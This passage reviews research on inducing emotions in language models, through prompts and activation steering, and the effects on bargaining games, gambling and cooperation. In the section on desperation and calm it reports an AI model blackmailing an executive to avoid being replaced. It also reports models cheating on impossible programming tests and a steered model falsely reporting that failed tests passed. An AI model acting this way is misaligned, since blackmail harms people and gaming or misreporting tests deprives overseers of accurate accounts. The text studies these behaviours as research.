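Researchers can let the game produce an emotion instead of choosing one in advance, then ask the model to rate its own state. Liu and colleagues ask for this rating after the observer has seen an unfair split. This is the only one of the four methods aimed at integral emotion. However, the rating serves as both the induction and the check, and asking for it may change the state being measured.

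Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of themselves with their activations. They ran eight models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, through 100 conversations of ten turns each. For each of four states, such as sad versus happy and bored versus interested, they trained a probe, which is a direction in the activations that separates text written in one state from text written in the other. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 and read the probe before and after the question.

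Asking the model for a rating moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point when the conversation continued without the question. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The ratings were also only weakly related to the state before the question. Even where the relationship was clear, the probe reading before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading after it explained 13.6%.

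When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe, the matching rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings carried some information. But in only 9 of the 32 was a rating more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three. A model's rating of its happiness, for example, might mostly reflect how interested it is. Larger models did no better within the range of sizes tested, though the study didn't include the largest commercial models.

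If an observer punishes more after rating its state, the interruption from the rating question may have caused the increase. Researchers can test for this by asking another group of agents a neutral question of the same length. Philippsen and colleagues' test of private ratings showed that experiments on people need the same control.

Some checks measure the induced emotion indirectly. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses six measures from psychology, covering reported state, memory and interpretation. In one of them, the model completes a description of an ambiguous situation, and the researchers check whether its interpretation leans towards the induced emotion. An anxious person, for example, might expect bad news from an unexplained phone call. A model that does the same has at least carried the induced state over to a new situation, which takes more than repeating the word "anxious".

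### Steering the activations

With activation steering, researchers don't have to change the prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, it holds a long list of numbers (5,376 in Google's Gemma 4 31B). Each layer uses these numbers and adds to them. Researchers look for a direction in the numbers that corresponds to an emotion, then shift the numbers in that direction.

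*Gemotions*, an open replication of Anthropic's emotion study on Gemma, sets out the recipe:

1. Have a language model write many short stories about characters with a given emotion, never naming the emotion. Repeat this for every emotion on the list.
2. Run the stories through the model under study and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations over all the stories about one emotion, and subtract the average over the stories about the others.
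4. Remove the directions in which emotionless dialogues also differ from each other, since these probably reflect topic or grammar.
5. While the model performs a task, add the result to its activations.

If *m*ₑ is the average for emotion *e* and *m*₋ₑ is the average for all the others, the emotion vector before the clean-up in step 4 is

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*₋ₑ

Suppose a model had only two activations, and they averaged (5, 2) on angry stories, (1, 3) on sad ones and (3, 1) on happy ones. The sad and happy stories together average (2, 2), so the anger vector is (5, 2) − (2, 2) = (3, 0). The second number drops out because it is no higher for anger than for the rest. (*Gemotions* subtracts the average over all the emotions, including *e* itself. With equal numbers of stories, this shortens the vector slightly but leaves its direction the same.)

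To steer, researchers replace the current activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × *v*ₑ / ‖*v*ₑ‖

where ‖ ‖ means length and *α* is the strength. Dividing by the vector's own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ makes *α* a fraction of the current activations. In the two-number model, if *h* is (6, 8), its length is 10, so steering towards anger at *α* = 0.05 adds 0.5 along the first number and gives (6.5, 8). A negative *α* steers away from the emotion. Researchers can also use the vector to read a state without changing it, by measuring how far *h* extends in that direction.

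Because the prompt never mentions anger, the model can't be following an instruction to act angry. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and steers the model on a prompt with no meaningful content, so any emotion in the output has to come from the activations. But the method needs access to those activations, which rules out most commercial models for outside researchers. The steering vector may also contain more than the emotion. Stories about anger probably include more arguments and injustices than stories about calm, and averaging keeps whatever the angry stories share.

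In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use scales instead of emotion words. Their system, E-STEER, adjusts valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) in Qwen3-8B. Dominance can separate anger from fear, which valence and arousal barely distinguish. To find the directions for these scales, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They keep the features that change most when only the emotion label in a prompt changes.

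Moderate settings usually worked best. An agent that planned and carried out multi-step tasks had a 28% higher success rate at the best dominance setting than at neutral, and about a 16% higher rate at the best settings for valence and arousal. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the results makes such gains look larger than they are. When Sun and colleagues replaced the chosen features with random ones on a logic test, performance varied 70.9% less across settings, so most of the effect on that test depends on the chosen features. None of their tasks involves an opponent with its own payoff.

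### Desperation and calm in Claude

In an April 2026 study, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotion concepts, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude write stories about each. *Gemotions* reports about 1,200 stories per emotion, or about 205,000 in all.

The researchers then checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages about its own emotion. In another test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, with only the dose changing between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which activity Claude preferred when offered pairs from a set of 64, and steering with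 a pleasant emotion while Claude read an option made it choose that option more often.

The blackmail test is the closest of their experiments to bargaining. Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The company emails it reads show that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

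Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72% and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same rates but attributes the 72% to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. Anthropic's summary describes steering with the two vectors separately, which fits Jeong's version better. The model was an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

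Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering towards it increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. In the terms of the money games, it gave up a possible concession in order to retaliate.

A similar pattern appeared in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. *The Method Actors*, an essay about the study, reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the cheating rate from 5% to nearly 70%.

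Steering away from "calm" increased cheating and produced capitalised outbursts. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A researcher who checks for desperation by reading an agent's messages could therefore conclude that the induction failed when it had in fact changed the agent's behaviour. In the gambling task, the text was plainly angry but the average choices did not change, so a researcher relying on the text could wrongly conclude that the induction had shifted them.

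Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors are mostly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to what the model is writing or about to write and don't persistently track its mood. If Claude writes a story about a grieving character, the vectors represent that character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own state when the story ends. This could explain the gambling result, because a story told before round 1 may no longer affect the model by round 20. Ho and colleagues could test this by reading an anger vector in every round.

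Attempts to repeat the results in other models have had mixed success. In *Gemotions*, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. *Gemotions* presents this as evidence that the vectors cause the behaviour. But each condition had only 100 trials, and even the largest difference, between 82% and 91%, has a p-value of about 0.06. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

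The result for cheating has held up better. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B an impossible programming task, and it cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a desperation vector reduced this to 64%, while a random vector of the same strength changed nothing. On another task, adding desperation raised cheating from 41% to 83%. In Gemma, however, steering with desperation had no effect on a task whose rules didn't make clear what counted as cheating.

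The researchers used stories about tasks going well or badly to build a "task badness" direction, which reduced Qwen's cheating further, to 39%. This direction partly overlaps with unpleasant emotions and partly reflects how the work is going. Something that looks like desperation may therefore include information that the last ten attempts failed.

### Role-play, demand, wording and damage

The most obvious alternative explanation for a prompted emotion is role-play: a model told "you are angry" may be playing an angry character. This may not matter to someone who has sent an agent to negotiate, since an agent playing an angry character is just as likely to lose the deal. But it affects how far the result generalises. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests classic psychological effects on language model agents, finds that a one-sentence persona can erase, weaken or reverse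 an effect, depending on the effect. An agent that is also told "you are a patient negotiator" might react quite differently to the same anger prompt.

Experimenter demand is the tendency of participants to do what they think the study is looking for. A model's training data probably covers ultimatum games and the finding that anger causes rejections, so a prompt that combines the two nearly reveals the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that some classic effects appear only when the prompt names the experiment. Researchers can reduce the problem by disguising the game and changing the payoffs, or by testing an emotion for which the training data is unlikely to include a standard result.

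Experimenters who study people also limit demand effects by not telling participants about the other conditions. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) shows that this can backfire with models, because a model may fill in details missing from the prompt differently in each condition. A model told only that it is angry might respond as if the proposer had cheated it before, while the researcher treats the anger as unrelated to the proposer. Stating the cause of the anger helps, as long as the neutral prompt describes an event in equal detail.

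Wording affects results even when the meaning stays the same, so one phrase can't represent an emotion. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested fixed emotional sentences placed before reasoning and knowledge questions. They usually changed average accuracy only a little, which is evidence against the idea that emotional wording simply makes models worse at everything. But the effects varied between tasks, models and emotions, which is a reason to test several phrasings in each condition.

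Steering avoids most of these problems, but strongly changing a model's activations can damage its output. Jeong steered nine small models at strengths from 0.005 to 0.05, adding the vector at every layer. An independent classifier found the expected change in emotion in 37 of 40 cases. At the highest strength, however, some models stopped writing usable text. Gemma 3 repeated single words, Qwen 2.5 drifted into Chinese, and Llama 3.2 became incoherent. If an agent in that condition rejects an offer, it would be wrong to call that retaliation.

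Damage to a model can also look like an improvement. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength at which they subtracted task badness, Qwen stopped cheating altogether. But in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. The cheating stopped because the model no longer registered the failure. A general ability test showed little of this damage. Scores on grade-school mathematics fell by only 5.8 points, and the model still solved the honest version of the task in all 20 runs.

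In a bargaining game, an agent steered towards calm might accept 2 dollars out of 10 because it no longer retaliates, or because it no longer detects that the split is uneven. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking the agent to state both payoffs before it decides. They also need to compare the calm vector with a random vector of the same strength (a control Lin and colleagues use in their games) and ideally with a vector for an unrelated emotion. Subtracting a nostalgia vector reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 83%, so part of an emotion vector's effect may not depend on the particular emotion.

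Steering is often far stronger than anything that occurs in normal use. The natural rise in task badness before Qwen cheated was about a tenth as large as the steering Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used to increase cheating. Steering can show that a state is able to change a choice, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary play.

### The dispute over "functional emotions"

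Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" because the steering results show that the representations affect what the model does. In an essay for The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust defends this use of "emotions" by comparing it with computer memory. People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing it remembers the way they do. She adds that a different word would probably prevent confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find.

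Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, accept that emotions can be defined by what they do, without requiring feelings, facial expressions or a body. But in June 2026 they argued in print that Anthropic's definition leaves out much of what emotions do in living things. In their view, emotions help an individual interpret a situation and then reorganise how it processes information in response.

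They find partial support for interpretation in Claude, whose representations respond flexibly to context. But they doubt that a consistent "fear" vector is a state of fear, because the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies have not found a uniform pattern of activity for each emotion. A consistent vector seems to them more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means.

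The method averages over about a thousand stories per emotion, so it would produce a single direction for fear even if every story activated the model differently. The existence of the vector therefore can't show that fear is uniform inside Claude, and its consistency can't be used as an argument against Claude. To find out whether fear is uniform, researchers would have to examine how much individual cases vary around the average.

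The more serious gap is that Claude seems to lack the reorganisation that emotion causes in people. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to act, and these changes last through the episode. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, where each step of computation has a fixed structure and a representation of fear influences the next word in the same way as any other feature of the context. The finding that emotion vectors are mostly local supports their view, since it suggests that no lasting state carries over from one passage to the next.

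But Anthropic's study wasn't designed to measure attention or the speed of decisions, so it can't show that they stay the same. Both could change even if the model's structure is fixed. Models of this kind use their activations to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, so steering an emotion could change what they attend to. A model that reasons in writing can also take more or fewer steps before it decides.

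*Breaking Bad*, published five months after the critique, offers some evidence of a broader change. Adding task badness made Qwen stop attempting honest solutions sooner, although it identified the tests as impossible just as often. Subtracting a moderate amount made it continue attempting them for longer. This change in persistence is closer to motivation than to word choice, but it falls short of the sustained reorganisation across several kinds of processing at once that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. The rise in task badness over a run may also just reflect the growing record of failures in the text.

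The dispute affects which human findings from the money games should carry over to models. If an anger vector mainly activates what a model has learned about angry people, the model should reproduce the best-known effects of anger, such as rejecting insulting offers. It should be less likely to reproduce effects that depend on a lasting change in the person, such as the influence on later offers that Andrade and Ariely found after the anger had faded.

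## What happens when a model is told that it feels an emotion?

In June 2024, Mozikov and colleagues published the first systematic study of emotion prompts in money games. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. Later that year, an enlarged team presented a follow-up paper, *EAI*, at NeurIPS. *EAI* added nine models, a public goods game, and four languages besides English.

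Both studies put one of five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness) into the model's instructions. As with the plagiarism prompts for anger, the instructions either give no cause for the emotion (the simplest prompt), attribute it to the other player, or attribute it to something outside the game. For example, the other player smells bad or has just finished a project that matters to the model. In the prompts with an outside cause, a dog has barked at the model, or the model has touched something slimy or just been through a breakup.

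The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0 so that a model would give nearly the same answer each time. Models didn't play each other. Ultimatum responders answered a fixed list of offers. In the repeated two-player games, the opponent followed one of five scripts: always cooperate, always defect, alternate, tit-for-tat, or the vindictive rule, which defects in every round after the model's first defection.

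### Refusing the money

*EAI* reports the effect of each emotion as an arrow, up or down from the same model's neutral condition. For the eleven models it tested in English, the arrows add up as follows (models that don't appear in a cell showed no change):

| Emotion | Dictator's gift | Proposer's offer | Responder's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 up, 9 down | 2 up, 9 down | 11 down |
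| Disgust | 3 up, 6 down | 2 up, 7 down | 11 down |
| Sadness | 6 up, 5 down | 6 up, 5 down | 1 up, 10 down |
| Fear | 3 up, 6 down | 5 up, 5 down | 4 up, 7 down |
| Happiness | 6 up, 4 down | 6 up, 3 down | 7 up, 4 down |

Anger and disgust made all eleven models accept fewer offers, and sadness did the same to ten of them. If each model had been equally likely to accept more or fewer offers, all eleven would have moved in the same direction only about once in 1,000 tries. However, the models learned from overlapping text, so they aren't eleven independent tests. Anger also made most models less generous with their own money, though two gave more as dictators and two offered more as proposers. The splits for fear and happiness are close to what chance would produce.

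An arrow gives no size. *EAI* provides sizes only for GPT-3.5, from a robustness check averaged over five runs:

| Emotion | Gives as dictator | Offers as proposer | Accepts as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Anger | 22.1% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27.2% | 28.0% | 5.4% |
| Fear | 32.3% | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Happiness | 39.6% | 37.4% | 62.2% |
| Sadness | 33.9% | 37.3% | 14.9% |

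The acceptance rate nearly doubled when the model was told it was happy and fell almost to zero when it was told it was angry. GPT-3.5 would also lose deals as a proposer when told it was angry, because its average offer was then below about 20%, a level that people commonly reject.

But GPT-3.5 refused too many offers for retaliation to explain its behaviour. In the June study, it rejected every offer when angry, even those that gave it almost the whole sum, whoever had caused the anger. A proposer who offers nearly everything has given it nothing to retaliate against. GPT-4 behaved more like an angry person. It accepted any offer of more than half in every emotional state, and anger made it reject less favourable ones. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 reason in writing first, it accepted more of the offers above half, but when angry it still refused many that clearly favoured it.

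The acceptance rates in *EAI* don't show this difference between the models because they average over six preset offers, at least half of which would give the responder 40% or more. A lower average could mean that a model refuses insultingly low offers or that it refuses all offers.

Some arrows are also doubtful. Four of the fifteen for GPT-3.5 don't match the percentages above. The worst mismatch is for happiness, which lowers acceptance in *EAI*'s main table but raises it in both the robustness check and the June study. The main table may combine more settings, but the paper doesn't explain the reversal. For GPT-4, the June study reports that disgust, fear and sadness left acceptance unchanged, while *EAI* has arrows for all three from the same version of the model, so some arrows probably represent very small changes.

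Even in the neutral condition, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate ranged from 25.8% to 47% over the five runs, a spread larger than the effect of fear. This variation does not account for the effect of anger, because acceptance under anger was at or near zero in every run.

### Who caused the anger

In people, anger at the other player has a stronger and more reliable effect than anger with another cause. The June study found a similar distinction in GPT-3.5, which gave away more in the dictator game when told that someone outside the game had made it angry, and less when told that the recipient had. GPT-4 split the money evenly under almost every prompt. It gave less only when told that it was angry or sad because of the recipient or for no stated reason, and the effect of anger disappeared when it wrote out its reasoning. It was also less sensitive to both emotions when the hypothetical sums were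 larger, up to 1 million dollars.

*EAI* allows a broader check, because it breaks down the dictator results by kind of prompt for 17 combinations of model and language. Two of these, GPT-4o in Arabic and in Chinese, have identical results in every game, probably through a copying error. Counting them once leaves 16:

| Cause of the anger | Gave less | Gave more | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | 15 | 1 | 0 |
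| Something outside the game | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| None stated | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Anger at the recipient nearly always reduced giving, while anger from elsewhere did not consistently raise or lower it. Anger without a stated cause had much the same effect as anger at the recipient. Perhaps the models assumed that the only other person in the prompt had caused it. If so, the simplest prompt often tests anger at the recipient, even though it appears to test incidental anger.

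Excluding the duplicate, anger made responders less likely to accept offers in 37 of 39 cases, whatever its cause. In people, by contrast, experiments on anger from outside the game gave mixed results.

The prompts that involve the other player change more than the emotion, because they also describe what that player has done. Even a calm person might give less money to a partner who had plagiarised their ideas than to one who had finished an important project. Neither study includes the control needed to separate the effect of the emotion from that of the partner's behaviour, a prompt in which the partner has plagiarised the model's ideas but the model feels calm. The wording also differs in strength, since the prompts that give a cause use "extremely angry" and the simple one uses only "angry".

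### Cooperation against a script

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, anger made models defect more, especially when the other player had caused it. *EAI* reports that fear did the same, that both effects appeared mainly in bigger models, and that happiness raised cooperation. In the June study, however, sadness and fear tended to make models cooperate more against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting.

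Whether this hurts a model depends on the script it faces. Both studies use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 dollars, and their sample games last ten rounds. That gives these totals:

| Opponent's script | Always defecting earns | Always cooperating earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40 | 30 |
| Alternate | 30 | 20 |
| Always defect | 20 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 22 | 30 |
| Vindictive | 22 | 30 |

Against three of the five scripts, defecting is the angry move, but it also pays more than cooperating. A model that defects more against these scripts is doing what its instructions ask, which is to aim for the highest possible score. It gives nothing up, so it hasn't retaliated. But when fear made GPT-4 cooperate with the alternating opponent, each act of cooperation cost it a dollar. Both models usually earned the most when they weren't told they felt an emotion.

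Using scripted opponents also limits what these games can show about how agents deal with each other. Tit-for-tat copies a defection, but it can't become angry or suspicious, or offer to make peace. If an angry agent played against another agent, the two might start a feud that no script would continue, or the other agent might calm the angry one down.

In their June study, Mozikov and colleagues got their most surprising result in the battle of the sexes. Without an emotion in the prompt, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite option even when the opponent alternated between the two options, so it earned nothing in half of the rounds. With anger or fear in the prompt, it adjusted to the alternation by round 3. Earlier researchers had changed how GPT-4 reasoned about the other player, and it then adjusted by round 5. Mozikov and colleagues conclude that the right emotion can make a model more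 adaptable.

A sample game from the study suggests that some of these seemingly cooperative choices may come from misreading the rules. GPT-4, told that it is angry, picks the option its partner prefers, which counts as the unselfish move in the study. Its written reasoning describes this option as a guaranteed 7 dollars, but the option pays nothing unless the partner picks it too.

In another sample game, GPT-3.5 is told that it is angry at an opponent who never gives in. It chooses its own preferred option in eight of ten rounds and ends with 14 dollars, when giving in every time would have earned it 70. Models without an emotion were just as stubborn in this game, so this may not be spite.

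In the public goods game, *EAI* placed five models in groups of generous contributors, free riders, or a mix that matches human groups. It classed each model's play as cooperating, free riding, matching what others gave, or following no clear strategy. The three OpenAI models tended to free ride, particularly when told they felt anger or disgust. OpenChat-7b, a small open model, cooperated most, though it and LLaMA2-70B often followed no clear strategy.

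The instructions in this game also set the goal of ending with as many tokens as possible. An OpenAI model that free rides when told it is angry is therefore following its instructions, and its more generous play under other conditions is what needs explaining.

### Likeness to people, and language

*EAI* compares each model's arrows with those in the row for human players. Of the 165 arrows for the eleven models in English, 73 (44%) match, slightly below the rate expected from guessing up or down at random. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had the most matches, with 9 out of 15 each, and GPT-4 had the fewest, with 4.

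These scores are weak evidence of how human the models are, because the human row's arrows for happiness and disgust are doubtful. The same paper's language tables reverse the arrow for happiness and acceptance. For disgust, the June study lists lower acceptance when the proposer causes the disgust and higher acceptance when something else does, but *EAI* merges the two into one upward arrow.

Mozikov and colleagues also conclude that a model reacts most like people in the language that dominated its training. GPT-3.5's matches fall from 9 to 6 in Russian, while those of GigaChat, which was trained mainly on Russian, rise from 5 to 9. This evidence is a shift of three arrows in one model and four in the other, both scored against the same faulty row.

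Language had a much larger effect than emotion on how much the models gave away overall. In the dictator game, Command R+ gave about half of the money in English, German and Russian, but 4% in Chinese. GPT-4o gave 13% in English and 48% in German. Anger, the emotion with the largest effect, lowered GPT-3.5's giving by only about 15 percentage points. The gaps between languages could reflect different norms in the training text, or a translated prompt that the models misunderstood. In both cases, an agent's behavior in one language is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

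### Acting the part

Each emotion prompt adds that the emotion can affect the model's choices, and the neutral prompt has no such sentence. A model could reasonably read this addition as a request to let the emotion show. The sample games fit this reading. In the one where GPT-4 misread the rules, its reasoning lists "Anger Influence" as one point among several and notes that anger might favour spiteful choices, as though it were planning how to play an angry character.

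GPT-3.5 stops playing the emotional role sooner. In one game it starts by punishing a partner for plagiarism, but only its first three explanations mention the plagiarism. The other seven are about the game and its earnings.

*Sparks of Rationality* calls this "thinking about emotion", as opposed to "emotional thinking". Its example is a model that avoids a gamble because the user wants it to show fear. The paper reports mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, whose choices were as exaggerated as GPT-3.5's refusals. The model chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble for a larger one. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When prompted to feel anger, it gambled more, even when the guaranteed sum was worth more than the gamble's average payout. Frightened people also become more cautious, but they still respond to the odds. Milder wording didn't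 reliably produce milder behaviour. When the researchers steered the model's activations instead, the shifts were smaller and less reliable, but closer to the human pattern.

A simpler explanation is that unpleasant words make a model more likely to give the negative answer, whatever the question. *EAI* reports some evidence for this from a test in which models judged whether an action was wrong. With negative emotions in the prompt, LLaMA-2 models tended to call almost everything wrong, which made them better at recognising bad actions but worse at recognising harmless ones. In bargaining, the same bias would lead a model to answer REJECT instead of ACCEPT, even if the proposed split provoked no anger.

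*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) counts against this as a general explanation. The study gave 17 open models one of five character descriptions, from fair and cooperative to ruthless and willing to harm others. Proposers chose between splitting 40 euros evenly and keeping 32. The share of fair offers fell from 91% for the kindest character to 17% for the most ruthless. Across the five characters, responders who were offered 8 of the 40 euros accepted 75 to 92% of the time.

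So an unpleasant description doesn't by itself produce refusals. A ruthless character takes the 8 euros, and an angry one turns them down. The models seem to work out what the described person would do, which is what role-play predicts. Ferraz and colleagues likewise see regularities that come from the prompt and no genuine motivation. (Their comparison with human responders is harder to use, because the paper describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers in one place and more punitive in another.)

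### What newer models do

The two bargaining games in *Sparks of Rationality* come closest to a replication. Qwen3 rejected more unfair offers when sadness or disgust was induced, as nearly all of the 2024 models had. Both results agree with most human experiments. Sadness also made Qwen3 give away more in the dictator game, as it does with people. The 2024 models had split six to five on this, so the newer result may not hold for other models.

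Emotion prompts had less effect outside these simple games. When Qwen3 was asked to set welfare payments for people described in short stories, adding anger or sadness to the prompt did not consistently change the amounts. In human studies, by contrast, angry people gave less and sad people gave more.

The two generations of research found different effects of reasoning. In 2024, written reasoning made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 less extreme. *Sparks of Rationality* finds that models follow an emotion more closely when they reason before answering, and can use the extra steps to justify it. Both findings can be true because reasoning helps a model do whatever it interprets as the task. Reasoning will steer a model away from refusing 95% of the pot if its goal is to earn money, and toward more fear if it interprets the prompt as a request for fear.

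Naming the emotion may matter a great deal. When Ho and colleagues induced anger with a story that never used the word, small models gambled about as well as before on average. But the gambling task, unlike the ultimatum game, has no opponent to be angry at, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same responders the same ultimatum offers under two conditions, one that names the emotion and one that induces it without naming it.

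Emotion studies also need a better measure of how much a model's choices vary when the prompt mentions no emotion. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tests many recent models on the dictator game with several neutral rewordings of the same instructions. If rewording the instructions changes how much a model gives as much as adding "you are angry" does, the effect can't be attributed to the emotion in particular. Neither of the 2024 studies reports that comparison.

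None of these later studies tests emotion prompts in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game or the trust game. The claim that anger makes agents defect and free ride therefore still rests on models from 2024 playing against scripted opponents. It may not hold for newer reasoning models, since de Melo and colleagues find that these react to a partner's displayed emotion only under some conditions and rely mostly on the partner's moves and reputation.

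## What happens when the emotion is added to the model's activations?

Telling a model that it is angry gives it a role to play, which steering its activations avoids. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues steered 23 small open models towards six emotions while the models made choices in seven kinds of game. Choices moved by about a quarter of the possible range on average, but a random vector moved them just as far, and only a small part of the movement matched how emotions affect people.

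### Games in disguise

Lin and colleagues hid textbook games inside other situations so that the models wouldn't recognise them. Some of these situations came from Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy board game. A program searched records of past matches for moments with the right structure. For instance, a moment counted as an ultimatum if one player could credibly threaten to capture a territory and another player's choice would decide whether the threat succeeded. Escalation games and auctions came from StarCraft II, a war video game. Two sides that both spend heavily on a contested base are in effect bidding for it, and the loser doesn't get back what it spent. GPT-4.1-mini generated the remaining scenes, which involve people in many different jobs.

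The researchers removed emotional words from the answers the models could choose. Two of them checked 80 scenes of each type and agreed on more than 85%. An appendix describes cutting the pool to 10 or 12 scenes per role, and it is unclear whether the main results come from the full pool or this short list.

The vectors were built from crowd workers' descriptions of emotional events, keeping only those where at least 80% of raters agreed on the emotion. GPT-5.2 rewrote the descriptions in a uniform style so that the vectors would reflect less of the original writing style. A classifier given only the proportions of nouns, verbs and other word types still identified the correct emotion 27% of the time, against 17% by chance, so some differences in style remained.

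Lin's team built the vectors in the usual way, but added each one to every layer in the middle third of a model at once, at strengths from 0.6 to 1.5. They did not scale the vectors to the length of the model's own activations, so the same strength could be a large change in one model and a small one in another. In the main experiment, the models always wrote their most likely answer, so their choices couldn't change by chance.

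### How far choices move, and in which direction

Lin and colleagues score each choice in two ways. If *y*₀ is the model's neutral choice, *y*ₑ its choice under emotion *e*, and *R* the distance between the lowest and highest possible choices, then

drift magnitude = average of |*y*ₑ − *y*₀| / *R*

aligned drift = average of *d* × (*y*ₑ − *y*₀) / *R*

Here *d* is +1 if human experiments predict that the emotion raises the choice, −1 if they predict that it lowers it, and 0 if they predict neither.

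Suppose a model receives ten unfair offers and rejects four in the neutral condition. A rejection counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, so *R* is 1. When steered towards anger, the model rejects three offers it had accepted and accepts one it had rejected. Four of its ten choices have changed, so the drift magnitude is 0.4. Since people reject more when they are angry, *d* is +1 and the aligned drift is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. If the model had switched two choices in each direction, the drift magnitude would still be 0.4, but the aligned drift would be zero.

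For a yes-or-no choice, the drift magnitude is the share of answers that flip. Two sets of answers decided by coin tosses would differ half the time, giving a drift magnitude of 0.5, so a model that scores 0.4 is close to that level.

Averaged over the 23 models, with written reasoning before each choice, the results are:

| Choice | Drift magnitude | Aligned drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum responder | 0.29 | 0.13 |
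| Trust game, both roles | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Stag hunt | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Escalation game | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Auction and beauty contest | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Only ultimatum responders moved clearly in the human direction. Their aligned drift reached 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.34 in Zamba2-2.7B and 0.38 in InternVL3-1B. Steering often changed the three Gemma models' answers, moving them by 19 to 34% of the range, but in no consistent direction. Their aligned drift was slightly below zero (−0.004 to −0.038).

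The responder's score is easier to do well on than the others because, in the human findings it is based on, anger, disgust, fear and sadness all raise rejection. A vector that only made a model more likely to write REJECT would therefore match the human findings for all four emotions. The same doubt applies to emotion prompts.

The escalation game has the opposite problem. Human evidence supports a prediction only for anger, which should keep people bidding, and fear, which should make them stop. The other four emotions count as zero. If the average includes them, as the formula implies, a model with the typical drift of 0.31 could score at most about 0.10, even if it responded to anger and fear exactly as people do. Lin and colleagues point to reversals in this game, such as −0.014 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and −0.015 for InternVL3-1B. These scores are tiny compared with the models' drift magnitudes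 of 0.42 and 0.37, so they look more like movement without a consistent direction than real reversals.

The auction is a fairer test because the list includes a prediction for each of the six emotions. The models' bids moved about as much as their other choices, and the aligned drift was still close to zero.

### A random vector moves choices just as far

To find out how much of the shift in choices came from emotion, Lin and colleagues repeated the games with a random steering vector. In all 23 models, the random vector moved choices slightly more than the emotion vectors did. In Llama-3.2-1B with written reasoning, for example, the average drift magnitude was 0.401 with the random vector and 0.393 with the emotion vectors.

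Most of the raw drift is therefore not specific to emotion. A small model may assign nearly equal probabilities to the options in many of these choices, so that adding almost any vector can change its decision. Without the random vector for comparison, a reader could have taken the drift magnitude of 0.393 as proof that emotion strongly affects Llama's decisions.

Aligned drift does distinguish the emotion vectors from random ones. For Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.063 with the emotion vectors and 0.006 with the random one, and no model scored above 0.008 with a random vector. So the emotion vectors carry some information about how people behave. But Llama's aligned drift falls by more than half, to 0.030, when the ultimatum responder role is excluded.

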